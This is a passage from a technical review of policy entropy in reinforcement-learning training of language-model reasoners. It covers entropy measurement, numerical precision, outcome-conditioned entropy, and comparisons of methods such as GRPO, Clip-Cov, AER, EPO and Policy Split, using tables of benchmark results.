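Many recipes discard questions that the model always or never solves, which can hide a decline in entropy. For example, a model might always solve 40 of 100 questions, sometimes solve 40 and never solve 20, with average entropies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 nats respectively. The average is 0.28 nats over all the questions and 0.30 after filtering. If training changes the counts to 70, 25 and 5 but each group's entropy stays the same, the overall average falls to 0.175 nats while the filtered average remains 0.30. Measuring entropy on a fixed set of unfiltered questions avoids this problem. Jin and colleagues set one of their targets this way, using responses to 1,000 randomly chosen training questions.

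### Rounding errors and mismatched software

Numerical precision mainly changes entropy itself, rather than how it is measured. Petrenko and colleagues attribute part of the entropy collapse in their runs to rounding, caused by a default setting that converts the model's outputs to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near a probability of 0.01, bfloat16 stores log-probabilities in steps of about 0.03, so the ratio of new to old probability can be off by 3%. That error is enough to push a true ratio of 1.17 past the clipping limit of 1.2.

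The paper proves that rounding biases the ratio upwards on average, so training hits the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which reduces entropy further. But its formula gives an average bias of only about 0.008% at this probability, so the proof explains the direction of the effect better than its size. In measurements, rounding changed the clipping outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Correcting the rounding and switching to float16, which has three more bits of precision, still turned an entropy collapse into a rise. The run did not separate the effect of those few tokens from the other benefits of float16.

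They also found that the gradient is wrong for tokens with a probability above about 0.9999999, because the distance from 1 rounds to zero. This affected 30% to 40% of tokens, many of them formatting or programming syntax. Recomputing the values in 64-bit precision fixed the error but made much less difference, because the gradients involved are tiny. The share of tokens an error affects is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters.

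Float16 also narrows the gap between the probabilities that the generation software and the training software assign to the same token, which can differ slightly. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) links a growing gap to abnormal entropy. In dense models, correcting for the gap eases entropy collapse. In mixture-of-experts models, as the gap grew, entropy collapsed in some runs and rose markedly in others. When entropy moves sharply for no clear reason, comparing the two sets of probabilities is a useful first check before changing the target or the coefficient.

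## Does higher entropy mean more useful exploration?

Even an exact measurement of policy entropy doesn't show what the model is uncertain about. For example, two models solving a quadratic equation might each be nearly certain of every token but one. At that position, the first model is evenly split between "Thus" and "So", and it tries to factor the equation either way. The second is evenly split between "Factor" and "Complete", and it then factors the equation or completes the square accordingly. Both models have an entropy of 0.69 nats at that position.

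Suppose that factoring fails on this equation and completing the square works, and that each model writes responses in groups of eight. All eight responses from the first model are wrong, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The second model produces both right and wrong answers in 127 groups out of 128. A controller that tracks token entropy can't distinguish the two models. Scheduling by entropy therefore relies on variation in wording rising and falling with variation in strategy.

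### Six objectives and no stable ranking

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, changing only the training objective. They compared GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov with two newer methods: EP-GRPO, which adjusts advantages by token entropy, and GTPO, which limits the entropy growth that penalties can cause.

The methods ranked differently by accuracy than by entropy. Among the smaller models, Clip-Cov ended with some of the lowest entropy but had the best average over five benchmarks. Among the larger ones, KL-Cov had the best average. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of the run, yet it scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500 at the two sizes, close to GRPO's 63.8% and 71.8%.

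Each objective had only one run per model size, and the averages give heavy weight to small tests. One AIME problem moves the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points, so the rankings could change between model sizes by chance even if entropy had a moderate effect on accuracy. GTPO's result, which is harder to dismiss, shows that a model can reach ordinary single-attempt accuracy even when its entropy is near zero for most of training.

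### Uncertainty in right and wrong answers

The program that computes rewards already marks each response as right or wrong, so splitting token entropy by outcome is easy. For a single question, if $p$ is the share of right responses,

$$\mathcal H=p\,\mathcal H_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,\mathcal H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Yu, Li and Wu report reward-conditioned entropy for 12 models, and in all of them wrong responses had higher token entropy than right ones. Hard questions could have caused this by producing both more errors and more uncertainty. To rule that out, the researchers compared right and wrong responses to the same question, using only questions with at least eight of each, which left 40 to 57 questions per model. Wrong responses still had higher entropy in every model, and the difference was statistically clear in all but the two GTPO models.

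*REWIND* (2026) reports a similar gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with entropy of 0.177 nats in correct responses and 0.371 in incorrect ones. At these values, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% would lower average entropy from 0.293 to 0.235 nats, even if entropy within each group stayed the same. Some of the drop that controllers counteract may therefore come only from fewer errors. But fewer errors can't explain a full collapse, because average entropy would still be 0.177 nats if every answer were correct.

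In the same data, wrong responses had lower entropy on questions the model seldom solved than on questions it usually solved. Extra variety may be most useful on those hard questions, where the model makes its mistakes with more confidence.

Right responses can also differ from one another in method or only in wording. For responses $Y$ with a right answer and valid reasoning, let $Z$ be the solution method. Then

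$$H(Y)=H(Z)+H(Y\mid Z)$$

The first term measures variety of method, and the second measures variety of wording and detail within each method. Raising $e$ to the power $H(Z)$ gives an effective number of methods. If a model uses three methods with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, that number is 2.2. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, it falls to 1.5, so the model retains 66% of its original variety.

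Yu, Li and Wu estimated this retention on 200 fixed questions, using a judge model to check the reasoning and human reviewers to audit the groupings. The table gives their results as percentages. Accuracy is the average over five benchmarks when the model always picks its most likely token, and pass@64 is measured on MATH500.

| Objective | 3B accuracy | 3B methods retained | 3B pass@64 | 7B accuracy | 7B methods retained | 7B pass@64 |
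|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 23.1 | 100 | 92.8 | 19.5 | 100 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 24.4 | 94.2 | 93.0 | 31.7 | 89.6 | 93.0 |
| *DAPO* | 24.4 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 33.4 | 88.8 | 92.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8 | 96.0 | 93.2 | 28.6 | 93.5 | not reported |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 35.7 | 92.3 | 94.0 |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 31.0 | 96.2 | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 24.0 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 31.4 | 85.9 | 89.6 |

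Training with every objective reduced the variety of methods the models used. Models that kept more of their methods tended to have higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 at 3 billion parameters and identical rankings at 7 billion. However, excluding GTPO, the pass@64 scores at each size differ by at most 12 problems out of 500, so the exact order means little. Keeping more methods also did not predict accuracy on a single attempt. EP-GRPO kept nearly all its methods but had the lowest single-attempt accuracy of the smaller trained models.

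### Varied rewards at low entropy

In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-calling agent whose attempts stayed varied while its entropy fell. Models fine-tuned on perfect demonstrations tend to repeat them, so all their rollouts earn the same reward. To avoid this common problem, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of successful and failed examples, with a label in each prompt marking the example as high-reward or low-reward. During reinforcement learning, they gave each rollout in a group one of the labels at random. In testing, they always used the high-reward label.

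Qwen2.5-7B was trained in four ways and tested on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Entropy is averaged over the first and last 70 steps, and the correlation is between entropy and reward across the steps of a run.

| Fine-tuning before RL | RL method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy, early to late (nats) | Correlation with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled successes and failures | RC-GRPO | 85.0 | 0.079 to 0.037 | −0.15 |
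| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO | 73.8 | 0.029 to 0.066 | +0.49 |
| Demonstrations only | GRPO | 48.8 | 0.037 to 0.216 | +0.06 |
| Demonstrations only | RC-GRPO | 46.3 | 0.104 to 0.317 | +0.09 |

The best run's entropy fell by more than half while its reward rose, and across the four runs, those with lower final entropy had higher accuracy. The percentages imply a test of 80 tasks, so RC-GRPO solved nine more tasks than GRPO did from the same starting point, but only two more on Llama-3.1-8B.

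The correlations are weaker evidence. The last two are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and −0.15 would account for only about 2% of the variation in reward. Entropy and reward can also change together over a run without either affecting the other. The experiment does establish that a group of rollouts can have varied rewards without high token entropy.

The label makes this possible because choosing it at random adds little entropy but strongly affects whether the response succeeds. A random choice between two labels adds at most 0.69 nats per response, or about 0.0014 nats per token in a 500-token response. The measured entropy excludes even this amount because the label is part of the prompt. Varying the label may not lead to new solutions, however, because the low-reward label elicits the kinds of failure that the model has already seen. The labels also did not help models that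 had learned only from demonstrations.

Zhong and colleagues suggest tracking the gap between the highest and lowest advantage in each group instead of entropy. When rewards are 0 or 1 and a group has mixed results, this gap equals $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of responses that succeed. The gap is 2.0 when four of eight responses succeed and 3.0 when only one does, so a larger gap can mean less variety in rewards. The share of groups with mixed rewards would be easier to interpret.

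### Random rewards

*Exploration vs Exploitation* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the coin-toss rewards described earlier. Without clipping, the model's entropy rose and its accuracy often improved. With clipping, its entropy fell and its accuracy on MATH500 sometimes declined, so lower entropy was not enough to raise accuracy.

A stronger model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, both this model and QwQ-32B also improved when trained on the harder problems that had not helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

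The paper's explanation is that concentrating probability helps a model whose likely answers are already right and can entrench a weaker model's errors. Its supporting calculation is less convincing. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, random rewards reduce the credit that the correct ones should receive by an expected $n(G-n)/G$. For 16 responses, the loss is 4 when eight are correct, but it is 1.75 both when 14 are correct and when only two are. The size of the loss alone therefore can't explain why stronger models gain.

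The paper concludes that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal link. Entropy could still have an effect that depends on the model and the problems. The runs also don't completely isolate entropy, because turning off clipping allows larger updates too.

### Productive and noisy entropy

*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, by Gu, Han and colleagues, tests whether only some entropy is worth keeping. Their baseline, a form of the REINFORCE algorithm, gives every right response an advantage of 1 and every wrong one −1. GRPO instead adjusts both values for difficulty, so when two of eight responses are right, they become 1.73 and −0.58.

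Gu and colleagues applied GRPO's adjustment to one side at a time, so that in this example the advantages were either 1.73 and −1 or 1 and −0.58. They trained Qwen3-4B and averaged its accuracy over five maths benchmarks:

| Adjustment for difficulty | Entropy compared with the baseline | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.7 |
| Right responses only | Higher | 55.3 |
| Wrong responses only | Lower | 54.5 |

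Accuracy rose in both cases, although entropy moved in opposite directions. The entropy preserved in the first case was labeled productive, and the entropy removed in the second was labeled noisy. Adjusting the right responses also reduced the share of questions on which every attempt failed. An entropy bonus raised entropy but didn't change that share much, so the added variety rarely produced a correct answer to a question that would otherwise have had none.

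These labels depend on the outcome. Entropy counts as productive here because accuracy rose with it. The adjustments also change which questions influence training most. Giving rare successes extra weight could raise accuracy for that reason alone, with higher entropy as a side effect.

Another test reversed GRPO's adjustment for either successes or failures. One version gave the largest rewards to successes on easy questions, which lowered entropy. The other gave the largest penalties to failures on hard questions, which raised it. Both versions did worse than GRPO and deteriorated late in training.

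Raising entropy indiscriminately still helped somewhat. Ordinary GRPO averaged 56.5%, a plain entropy bonus raised this to 57.5%, and clip-higher reached 58.8%. The new method, AsymGRPO, sets separate adjustment strengths for right and wrong responses, and it reached 59.4% with strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 respectively. Changing the strength for wrong responses from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered the score to 56.6%, so AsymGRPO's lead over clip-higher may not be reliable.

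### The case for watching entropy

Very low entropy is a good indicator of collapse, but entropy at ordinary levels shows little about the variety of solution methods. A response determines its solution method, so the entropy over methods can't exceed the entropy over whole responses, which is the expected sum of the token entropies. At 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token response has a total of 0.5 nats, equivalent to at most 1.6 equally likely methods. At 0.2 nats per token, the total is 100 nats, and the limit is too high to be useful.

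GTPO's results fit this account. Its entropy collapsed early, and it had the lowest pass@64 and retained the fewest methods at both model sizes. These weaknesses did not show in its single-attempt accuracy.

Many methods that preserve entropy also improve pass@k, including AER from Zhang and colleagues. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 65.3% pass@k with a plain entropy bonus, compared with 61.6% for GRPO, even though entropy eventually exploded. GRPO was a weak baseline, however, because it lowered the model's average single-attempt accuracy from 37.8% to 34.9%.

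*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), a review of exploration methods, lists clip-higher, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and training on forking tokens as methods evaluated by entropy rather than pass@k. A higher entropy curve confirms that a method preserves entropy, but showing that the method improves exploration requires separate evidence.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave models at least 1,024 attempts at each question in their main comparisons. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained with an entropy controller, solved 26 questions that its starting model had missed and failed on 86 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,685. Entropy control evidently did not prevent this small net loss, though it may have reduced it. Chance also affects the counts, because a model solves some questions only once in thousands of attempts. Wu and colleagues also found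 that in some models, average token entropy rose during training while the entropy of final answers fell.

Lowering entropy tends to work only for a while. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* reports gains from it, but in *No Free Lunch* most base models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, some to below their starting accuracy. The early gain came mainly from following instructions better, and connecting words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving. In one programming run in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), accuracy peaked at 15.8% at step 20 and ended at 8.3%, with degenerate responses that ran to the length limit.

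### Measuring answers and methods

Semantic entropy measures variety in what responses mean instead of how the model words them. SENT, the method in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, samples eight responses per question before training and groups them by final answer. If $P(C_i)$ is the share of probability in group $C_i$, then

$$H_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

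If five responses give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 7, and all eight count equally, semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. SENT's formula instead weights each response by its probability. The probabilities of whole responses shrink with length and differ by many powers of ten, so a single response, often a short one, would usually dominate. The reported values, mostly between 1.0 and 1.75 nats, suggest that the software weights responses more evenly.

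SENT uses semantic entropy only to order the training questions, starting with those where it is low, and does not measure it again during the run. It also applies a KL penalty to tokens with low token entropy and a stronger one to those with high covariance.

Semantic entropy computed by grouping solutions by final answer doesn't measure whether the methods differ or whether the answer is correct. Eight correct solutions by eight different methods have a semantic entropy of zero, the same as eight copies of one solution. Eight copies of one wrong answer also score zero, so SENT would place that question among the easiest.

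Ordering the questions by semantic entropy added only 0.5 points to accuracy once the token penalties were in place. Averaged over six benchmarks with 16 attempts per question, accuracy was 35.4% with GRPO, 42.1% with the ordering alone, 43.3% with the penalties alone and 43.8% with both. Dividing the questions into three stages instead of two gave 42.3%, less than with the penalties alone.

Other signals use more of the information that training already produces. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates the entropy of whole responses separately for each question, using the samples that GRPO has already drawn. This shows differences between subject areas that a batch average hides, but the estimate still counts differences in wording as entropy.

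*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) considers token entropy together with whether the response is correct. When the model rewrote a correct response from a high-entropy passage onward, it was less likely to be correct again than when it restarted from a low-entropy passage. Exploratory words such as "try" and "instead" also appeared at uncertain positions in both correct and incorrect responses. The paper therefore proposes rewarding uncertain choices more strongly in correct responses and concentrating penalties on confident choices in incorrect ones. The entropy discrepancy described earlier also depends on the difference between correct and incorrect samples.

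*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li et al.) proposes attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text when it writes a token. Attention entropy correlates only weakly with token entropy, so it adds information, but it doesn't directly measure whether the model's attempts differ from one another.

| Signal | What it measures | What it needs | What it can miss |
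|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy by outcome | Uncertainty in right and wrong responses | Rewards and token probabilities | Whether method or wording varies |
| Semantic entropy, as in SENT | Variety of final answers | Several responses and comparable answers | Variety of method; confident errors |
| Group entropy | Uncertainty over whole responses to a question | GRPO's existing samples | Whether method or wording varies |
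| Attention entropy | Spread of attention over earlier text | Attention weights | Whether attempts differ |
| Share of groups with mixed rewards | How many questions give GRPO a learning signal | Existing rewards | New methods that don't yet succeed |
| Effective number of methods | Variety among valid solutions | Many right responses, a judge model and human checks | Questions the model seldom solves |
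| pass@k | Whether repeated attempts find an answer | Many attempts and an answer key | Different routes to the same answer |

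## Why does the right level of entropy differ between tasks and models?

An entropy bonus that helps on one set of questions can hurt on another. Before designing AER, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base using GRPO with a fixed entropy bonus, once on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and once on a mixture of AIME and AMC competition problems. Larger coefficients raised test accuracy on the competition problems but lowered it on the word problems, and responses grew longer in both cases. A coefficient of 0.1 was too large for either set, with accuracy dropping suddenly as response length rose sharply.

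A primary-school problem usually has a short, standard solution that the model already knows, so extra variety mostly adds chances for error. On a competition problem, the model's first approach often fails, so it has to try others. However, the experiment compares coefficients rather than entropy levels, and the same coefficient may have produced different entropy on the two problem sets. It is good evidence that the best coefficient depends on the questions, but weaker evidence about the best entropy level.

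### Easy questions drain entropy

Rewards also push entropy down at different speeds. Entropy falls when the advantage favours what the model already finds likely, and Cui and colleagues measured a larger covariance on easier questions. A toy case shows why. Suppose a question has only two possible responses, one right and one wrong, and GRPO computes the advantages. The covariance formula then gives these changes:

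| Chance that the model is right | Entropy now (nats) | Change per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | +0.06 |
| 20% | 0.50 | +0.18 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| 95% | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Training sharpens the model's distribution over responses on easy questions, where the more likely response is already right. When the more likely response is wrong, as on hard questions, training flattens the distribution until the right response becomes the more likely one. Entropy falls most at a success rate of about 77%, because a model that is nearly always right has little entropy left to lose.

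In practice, hard questions don't always add entropy. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and spreads the other 80% over many different wrong answers, the right answer may still be the most likely one, in which case rewarding it lowers entropy. The formula also predicts individual steps poorly. Jin and colleagues recorded the covariance in five training set-ups and found that it correlated only weakly with the actual entropy changes. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, while their runs used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter.

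### The same number means different things

AER sets its target relative to initial entropy because initial entropy varies with the model, the questions and the sampling temperature. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 cut initial entropy roughly tenfold, so a fixed target of 0.2 nats would let entropy fall a lot at temperature 1 but require it to rise at 0.6.

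Temperature affects entropy more than one might expect. For three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduces entropy only from 0.80 to 0.48 nats, far less than a factor of ten. Two other effects probably account for the rest. First, a lower temperature nearly eliminates the long tail of the vocabulary. If one token has 95% of the probability and the other 5% is spread evenly over 150,000 nonsensical tokens, the same change in temperature reduces entropy from 0.79 nats to less than 0.0001. Second, a model that samples fewer odd tokens seldom has to continue a text for which its next-token predictions are uncertain.

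The same model's starting entropy can vary between teams. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began at 0.37 nats in Jin and colleagues' runs and at about 0.25 in the OPEFO experiments. Differences in the questions, the prompt wording and the averaging method could all contribute.

### Training settings and test subjects

Jin and colleagues identify three factors that change entropy during training: the clipping limits, the number of updates per batch and the variety of the training questions. Their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B show how much the first two can change entropy. The scores are percentages averaged over five maths benchmarks.

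| GRPO set-up | Final entropy (nats) | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Two updates | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| Four updates | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Four updates, looser upper limit (0.28) | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Four updates, looser lower limit (0.28) | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Four updates, tighter lower limit (0.12) | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| Four updates, no clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

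Final entropy varies by a factor of 34, but pass@1 varies by less than 3 points, with no clear relation to entropy. Pass@64 follows entropy more closely, so the right level depends partly on whether the model will get one attempt or many.

To test the effect of variety, the team sorted the 17,000 training questions into 1,000 clusters of similar questions and trained only on the largest clusters. The clustered set had lower entropy than a random set of the same size at four of the five sizes. With about 2,500 questions, entropy ended at 0.087 nats for the clustered set and 0.104 for the random set. With about 600, it ended at 0.024 and 0.029, respectively.

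Two runs used an adaptive entropy bonus with different targets. With a target of 0.2 nats, pass@1 in maths averaged 43.1%, below the 45.0% of GRPO without a bonus. With the model's starting entropy of 0.37 nats as the target, it averaged 45.4%. The method matters as much as the target. Three other methods also ended near 0.2 nats, but KL-Cov scored 43.5%, Clip-Cov 45.0%, and Jin and colleagues' own method 45.7%, which is 2.6 points above the adaptive bonus at that entropy. Jin and colleagues' method multiplies the loss on rewarded tokens by a weight between 0 and 1, which it lowers by 0.05 when entropy is below 0.2 nats and raises by 0.05 otherwise.

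The best entropy level for maths may also be bad for other subjects. All these runs trained on maths alone. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, GRPO with four updates scored 12.4%, the bonus with a target of 0.2 scored 7.2%, and the bonus with the higher target scored 6.3%.

Such patterns also don't carry over reliably to another model. The rank correlation between entropy and instruction following was +0.63 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but −0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, the Llama values are consistent with a ranking of only six runs, and with six runs a correlation must reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so the reversal could be due to chance.

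### One method, five results

Comparing papers that tested the same method seems an obvious way to find out which models need more entropy. Clip-Cov is a good candidate because so many teams use it as a baseline. These are its results on AIME 2024, in per cent correct per attempt:

| Source | Model | Training questions | Longest response (tokens) | GRPO | Clip-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepScaleR | about 8,000 | 20.5 | 30.8 |
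| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | DeepScaleR | about 8,000 | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-Math-17k | 4,096 | 24.4 | 27.1 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-Math-17k | 4,096 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | DAPO-Math-17k | 8,192 | 15.9 | 13.9 |

The first and last rows differ not only in model but also in training data, batch size, length of training and choice of checkpoint, so we can't conclude from them that Qwen3 models benefit from Clip-Cov and Qwen2.5-7B doesn't. Zhang and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025, while Chen and colleagues trained for 400 steps.

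The two rows for Qwen2.5-Math-7B show how much such details matter. The model, training questions and length limit are the same, yet plain GRPO scored 7 points higher in one paper than in the other, a difference more than twice the larger of the two gains from Clip-Cov. The testing procedures also differed. Jin and colleagues sampled from the full distribution at temperature 1, while Chen and colleagues used temperature 0.7 and allowed at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. These settings hide some of the harm caused when a high-entropy policy picks rare tokens, which could be why Clip-Cov gained more in Chen and colleagues' test.

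The cleanest comparison is between two results from Chen and colleagues, because the same team ran both. Clip-Cov gained 2.7 points on the maths model and lost 2.0 on the general one. But the length limits differed, and 2 points on AIME is only 0.6 of a problem per attempt.

It is uncertain whether Clip-Cov works because of its covariance score. Jin and colleagues tested a control that zeroes the gradient of randomly chosen rewarded tokens, in the same proportion as Clip-Cov. The control averaged 44.9% on the five maths benchmarks and scored 34.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 45.0% and 32.0% for Clip-Cov.

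### Tasks with many turns

An agent that acts over many turns may do best to explore early and act reliably later, but the same network chooses every action. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that can last more than 30 turns and give a reward of 1 or 0 only at the end. When they trained with PPO, entropy swung up and down and the reward stagnated. They call this the exploration–exploitation cascade failure. In their account, a change in entropy at one turn alters the text that every later turn builds on, and no reward arrives in between to correct it.

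They first tried the natural remedy, an entropy bonus that decays from early turns to late ones, but it did worse than a uniform bonus. They attribute this to the turns sharing parameters, so that a bonus on some turns affects all of them. The paper describes the evidence for this differently in two passages. In one, the entropy curves with and without the decaying bonus are nearly identical for both early and late turns. In the other, entropy at late turns drops too fast with the decaying bonus, which would mean that the weighting did have some turn-specific effect.

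Their method, EPO, compares entropy with the run's own past instead of a preset target. Let $\bar{\mathcal H}$ be the average entropy over all earlier training steps. On top of an ordinary entropy bonus, each token pays a penalty when its entropy $H_t$ leaves a corridor around that average:

$$P_t=\max(0,\ \kappa_l\bar{\mathcal H}-H_t)+\max(0,\ H_t-\kappa_r\bar{\mathcal H})$$

With invented values of $\kappa_l=0.5$, $\kappa_r=2$ and a past average of 0.8 nats, the corridor runs from 0.4 to 1.6 nats. A token with an entropy of 2 nats gets a penalty of 0.4, and so does a completely certain token, which has zero entropy. If entropy is as uneven here as in maths, where half of all positions are below 0.01 nats, most tokens lie below the corridor and the penalty pushes their entropy up, much as an entropy bonus would.

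The average of past entropy adapts to any model without calibration, but it lags behind the current entropy. In the successful run that Xu and colleagues show, entropy fell from about 1.2 to 0.3. If it had fallen linearly, the average at the end would have been 0.75, 2.5 times the entropy at that point. The corridor therefore slows any lasting decline in entropy as well as damping swings.

A phase weight multiplies the penalty at step $k$:

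$$\beta_k=1+e^{-\gamma k/k_{\text{mid}}}$$

where $k_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint of the run. With $\gamma=1$, the weight is 2 at the start, 1.37 halfway and 1.14 at the end. The paper's summary speaks of a transition to strong stabilisation, but under this formula the smoothing is strongest at the start.

Xu and colleagues tested EPO with Qwen2.5-7B on ScienceWorld, where an agent carries out science experiments in a text world, and with Qwen2.5-3B on ALFWorld, where it does household tasks. They did three runs on each. The table gives average success rates (%) after convergence.

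| Benchmark and algorithm | Seen variants, without EPO | Seen variants, with EPO | Unseen variants, without EPO | Unseen variants, with EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, PPO | 38.4 | 96.8 | 39.1 | 96.2 |
| ScienceWorld, GRPO | 81.6 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| ALFWorld, PPO | 72.3 | 73.4 | 70.9 | 74.3 |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 63.3 | 75.8 | 63.5 | 75.4 |

The headline gain of 152%, in the first row, comes from adding EPO to an unstable PPO run, but switching from PPO to GRPO without EPO recovers most of it. On the seen ALFWorld tasks, EPO lowered PPO's peak success rate from 95.8% to 85.4%. EPO seems to help most when the underlying algorithm is unstable, which doesn't mean that the task needs more entropy.

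Removing each part in turn suggests that the smoothing matters most. Without it, success on ScienceWorld levelled off at 50% to 60%. Replacing the phase weight with a constant slowed early training on ALFWorld but led to about the same final result. Xu and colleagues also prove that accumulated entropy drift grows in proportion to the number of turns if the policy stays inside the corridor, and at worst with the square of that number if it doesn't. For 20 turns, the worst-case drift outside the corridor is 10.5 times the drift inside it. That figure assumes that drift grows by the same amount every turn and that the policy stays inside the corridor, which a penalty encourages but can't guarantee.

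### Two levels in one model

In *Policy Split*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from models that already reason well and have low entropy. They argue that forcing such a model to vary its answers can undo skills it has, so they train one network in two modes. The normal mode learns from correctness alone. A system prompt that asks for unusual lines of thought switches on the high-entropy mode, which gets extra credit for tokens to which both modes assign low probability. Each mode generates half of the rollouts and both learn from all of them, so the normal mode can learn solutions that only the high-entropy mode found.

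Three Qwen3 models were trained on 20,000 maths questions. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over benchmarks in maths, science and general knowledge. Entropy is in brackets, converted from bits to nats.

| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1 (0.29) | 70.0 (0.33) | 73.9 (0.31) |
| GRPO | 55.9 (0.28) | 70.0 (0.33) | 74.3 (0.30) |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 56.6 (0.49) | 70.6 (0.42) | 74.3 (0.40) |
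| Policy Split, normal mode | 56.8 (0.57) | 71.8 (0.42) | 75.2 (0.49) |
| Policy Split, high-entropy mode | 53.2 (0.62) | 70.5 (0.55) | 71.5 (0.61) |

These results support the method more than they support its premise. An ordinary entropy bonus raised entropy by a quarter to three quarters over GRPO without lowering average accuracy at any model size. But when Yao and colleagues raised the coefficient of the extra credit from 0.03 to 0.10 on the smallest model, entropy reached 1.07 nats and accuracy fell to 49.2%. Strong models evidently tolerate some extra entropy, and the danger is in adding too much.

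Clip-Cov barely changed the entropy of these models. On the two AIME sets combined, it scored 2.7 points below GRPO at 1.7B, 0.2 above at 4B and 1.7 below at 8B. The runs were short (a single pass through the data in batches of 256), and GRPO itself had hardly lowered entropy, so Clip-Cov had little decline to prevent.

Policy Split most clearly shows that the right level of entropy depends on what the user wants, even within one network. Its high-entropy mode was less accurate on average than its normal mode, which makes it a worse choice for a user who wants one correct answer. With eight attempts, however, the high-entropy mode solved more questions at every model size, for example 86.5% against 84.9% at 8B. In creative writing, a judge model rated the high-entropy mode's stories at 62.5 out of 100 for creativity, compared with 57.9 for the normal mode and 57.7 for the untrained model.

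### Calibrating for a new run

Setting the target as a fraction of initial entropy is the simplest way to calibrate it, since this takes only one measurement. Zhang and colleagues kept AER's default of 40% when they moved to the DAPO-Math-17k questions and to Qwen2.5-7B. AER stayed ahead of clip-higher throughout and finished level with or ahead of GRPO. But the best fraction doesn't seem to transfer between setups. In AER's tests on Qwen3-8B-Base, a target of 40% of initial entropy scored 1.3 points higher than one of 100%. In the runs by Jin and colleagues, a target of 0.2 nats, or 55% of initial entropy, scored 2.3 points lower than one of 100%.

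One reason may be that initial entropy includes every kind of uncertainty. A base model without a consistent answer format has high entropy that it can safely lose, whereas a model that has already been through reinforcement learning may have lost too much before the run begins. A target set at a fixed fraction of initial entropy would therefore preserve formatting noise in the base model and could keep entropy too low in the other.

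The entropy level also affects accuracy more on some benchmarks than on others. As AER's target went from 20% to 120% of initial entropy, accuracy on MATH500 stayed between 88.8% and 89.4%, while on AIME 2025 it ranged from 20.7% to 25.1%. An engineer who tunes the target on easy questions would see almost no difference between targets.

Difficulty weights address this by giving the bonus only to questions the model usually fails, but they rely on a rough estimate of its success rate. With eight responses and AER's default pivot, a question gets a bonus if at most one response is right. That happens 94% of the time when the true success rate is 5%, 50% when it is 20%, and 4% when it is 50%. The weights therefore separate very hard questions from much easier ones, but assign the bonus almost at random when the success rate is near 20%. They also treat a question with a wrong answer key as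 a hard one, so it would get the full bonus for the whole run. The model's uncertainty about the text of the question can't replace the success rate, because Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.07 between that uncertainty and accuracy.

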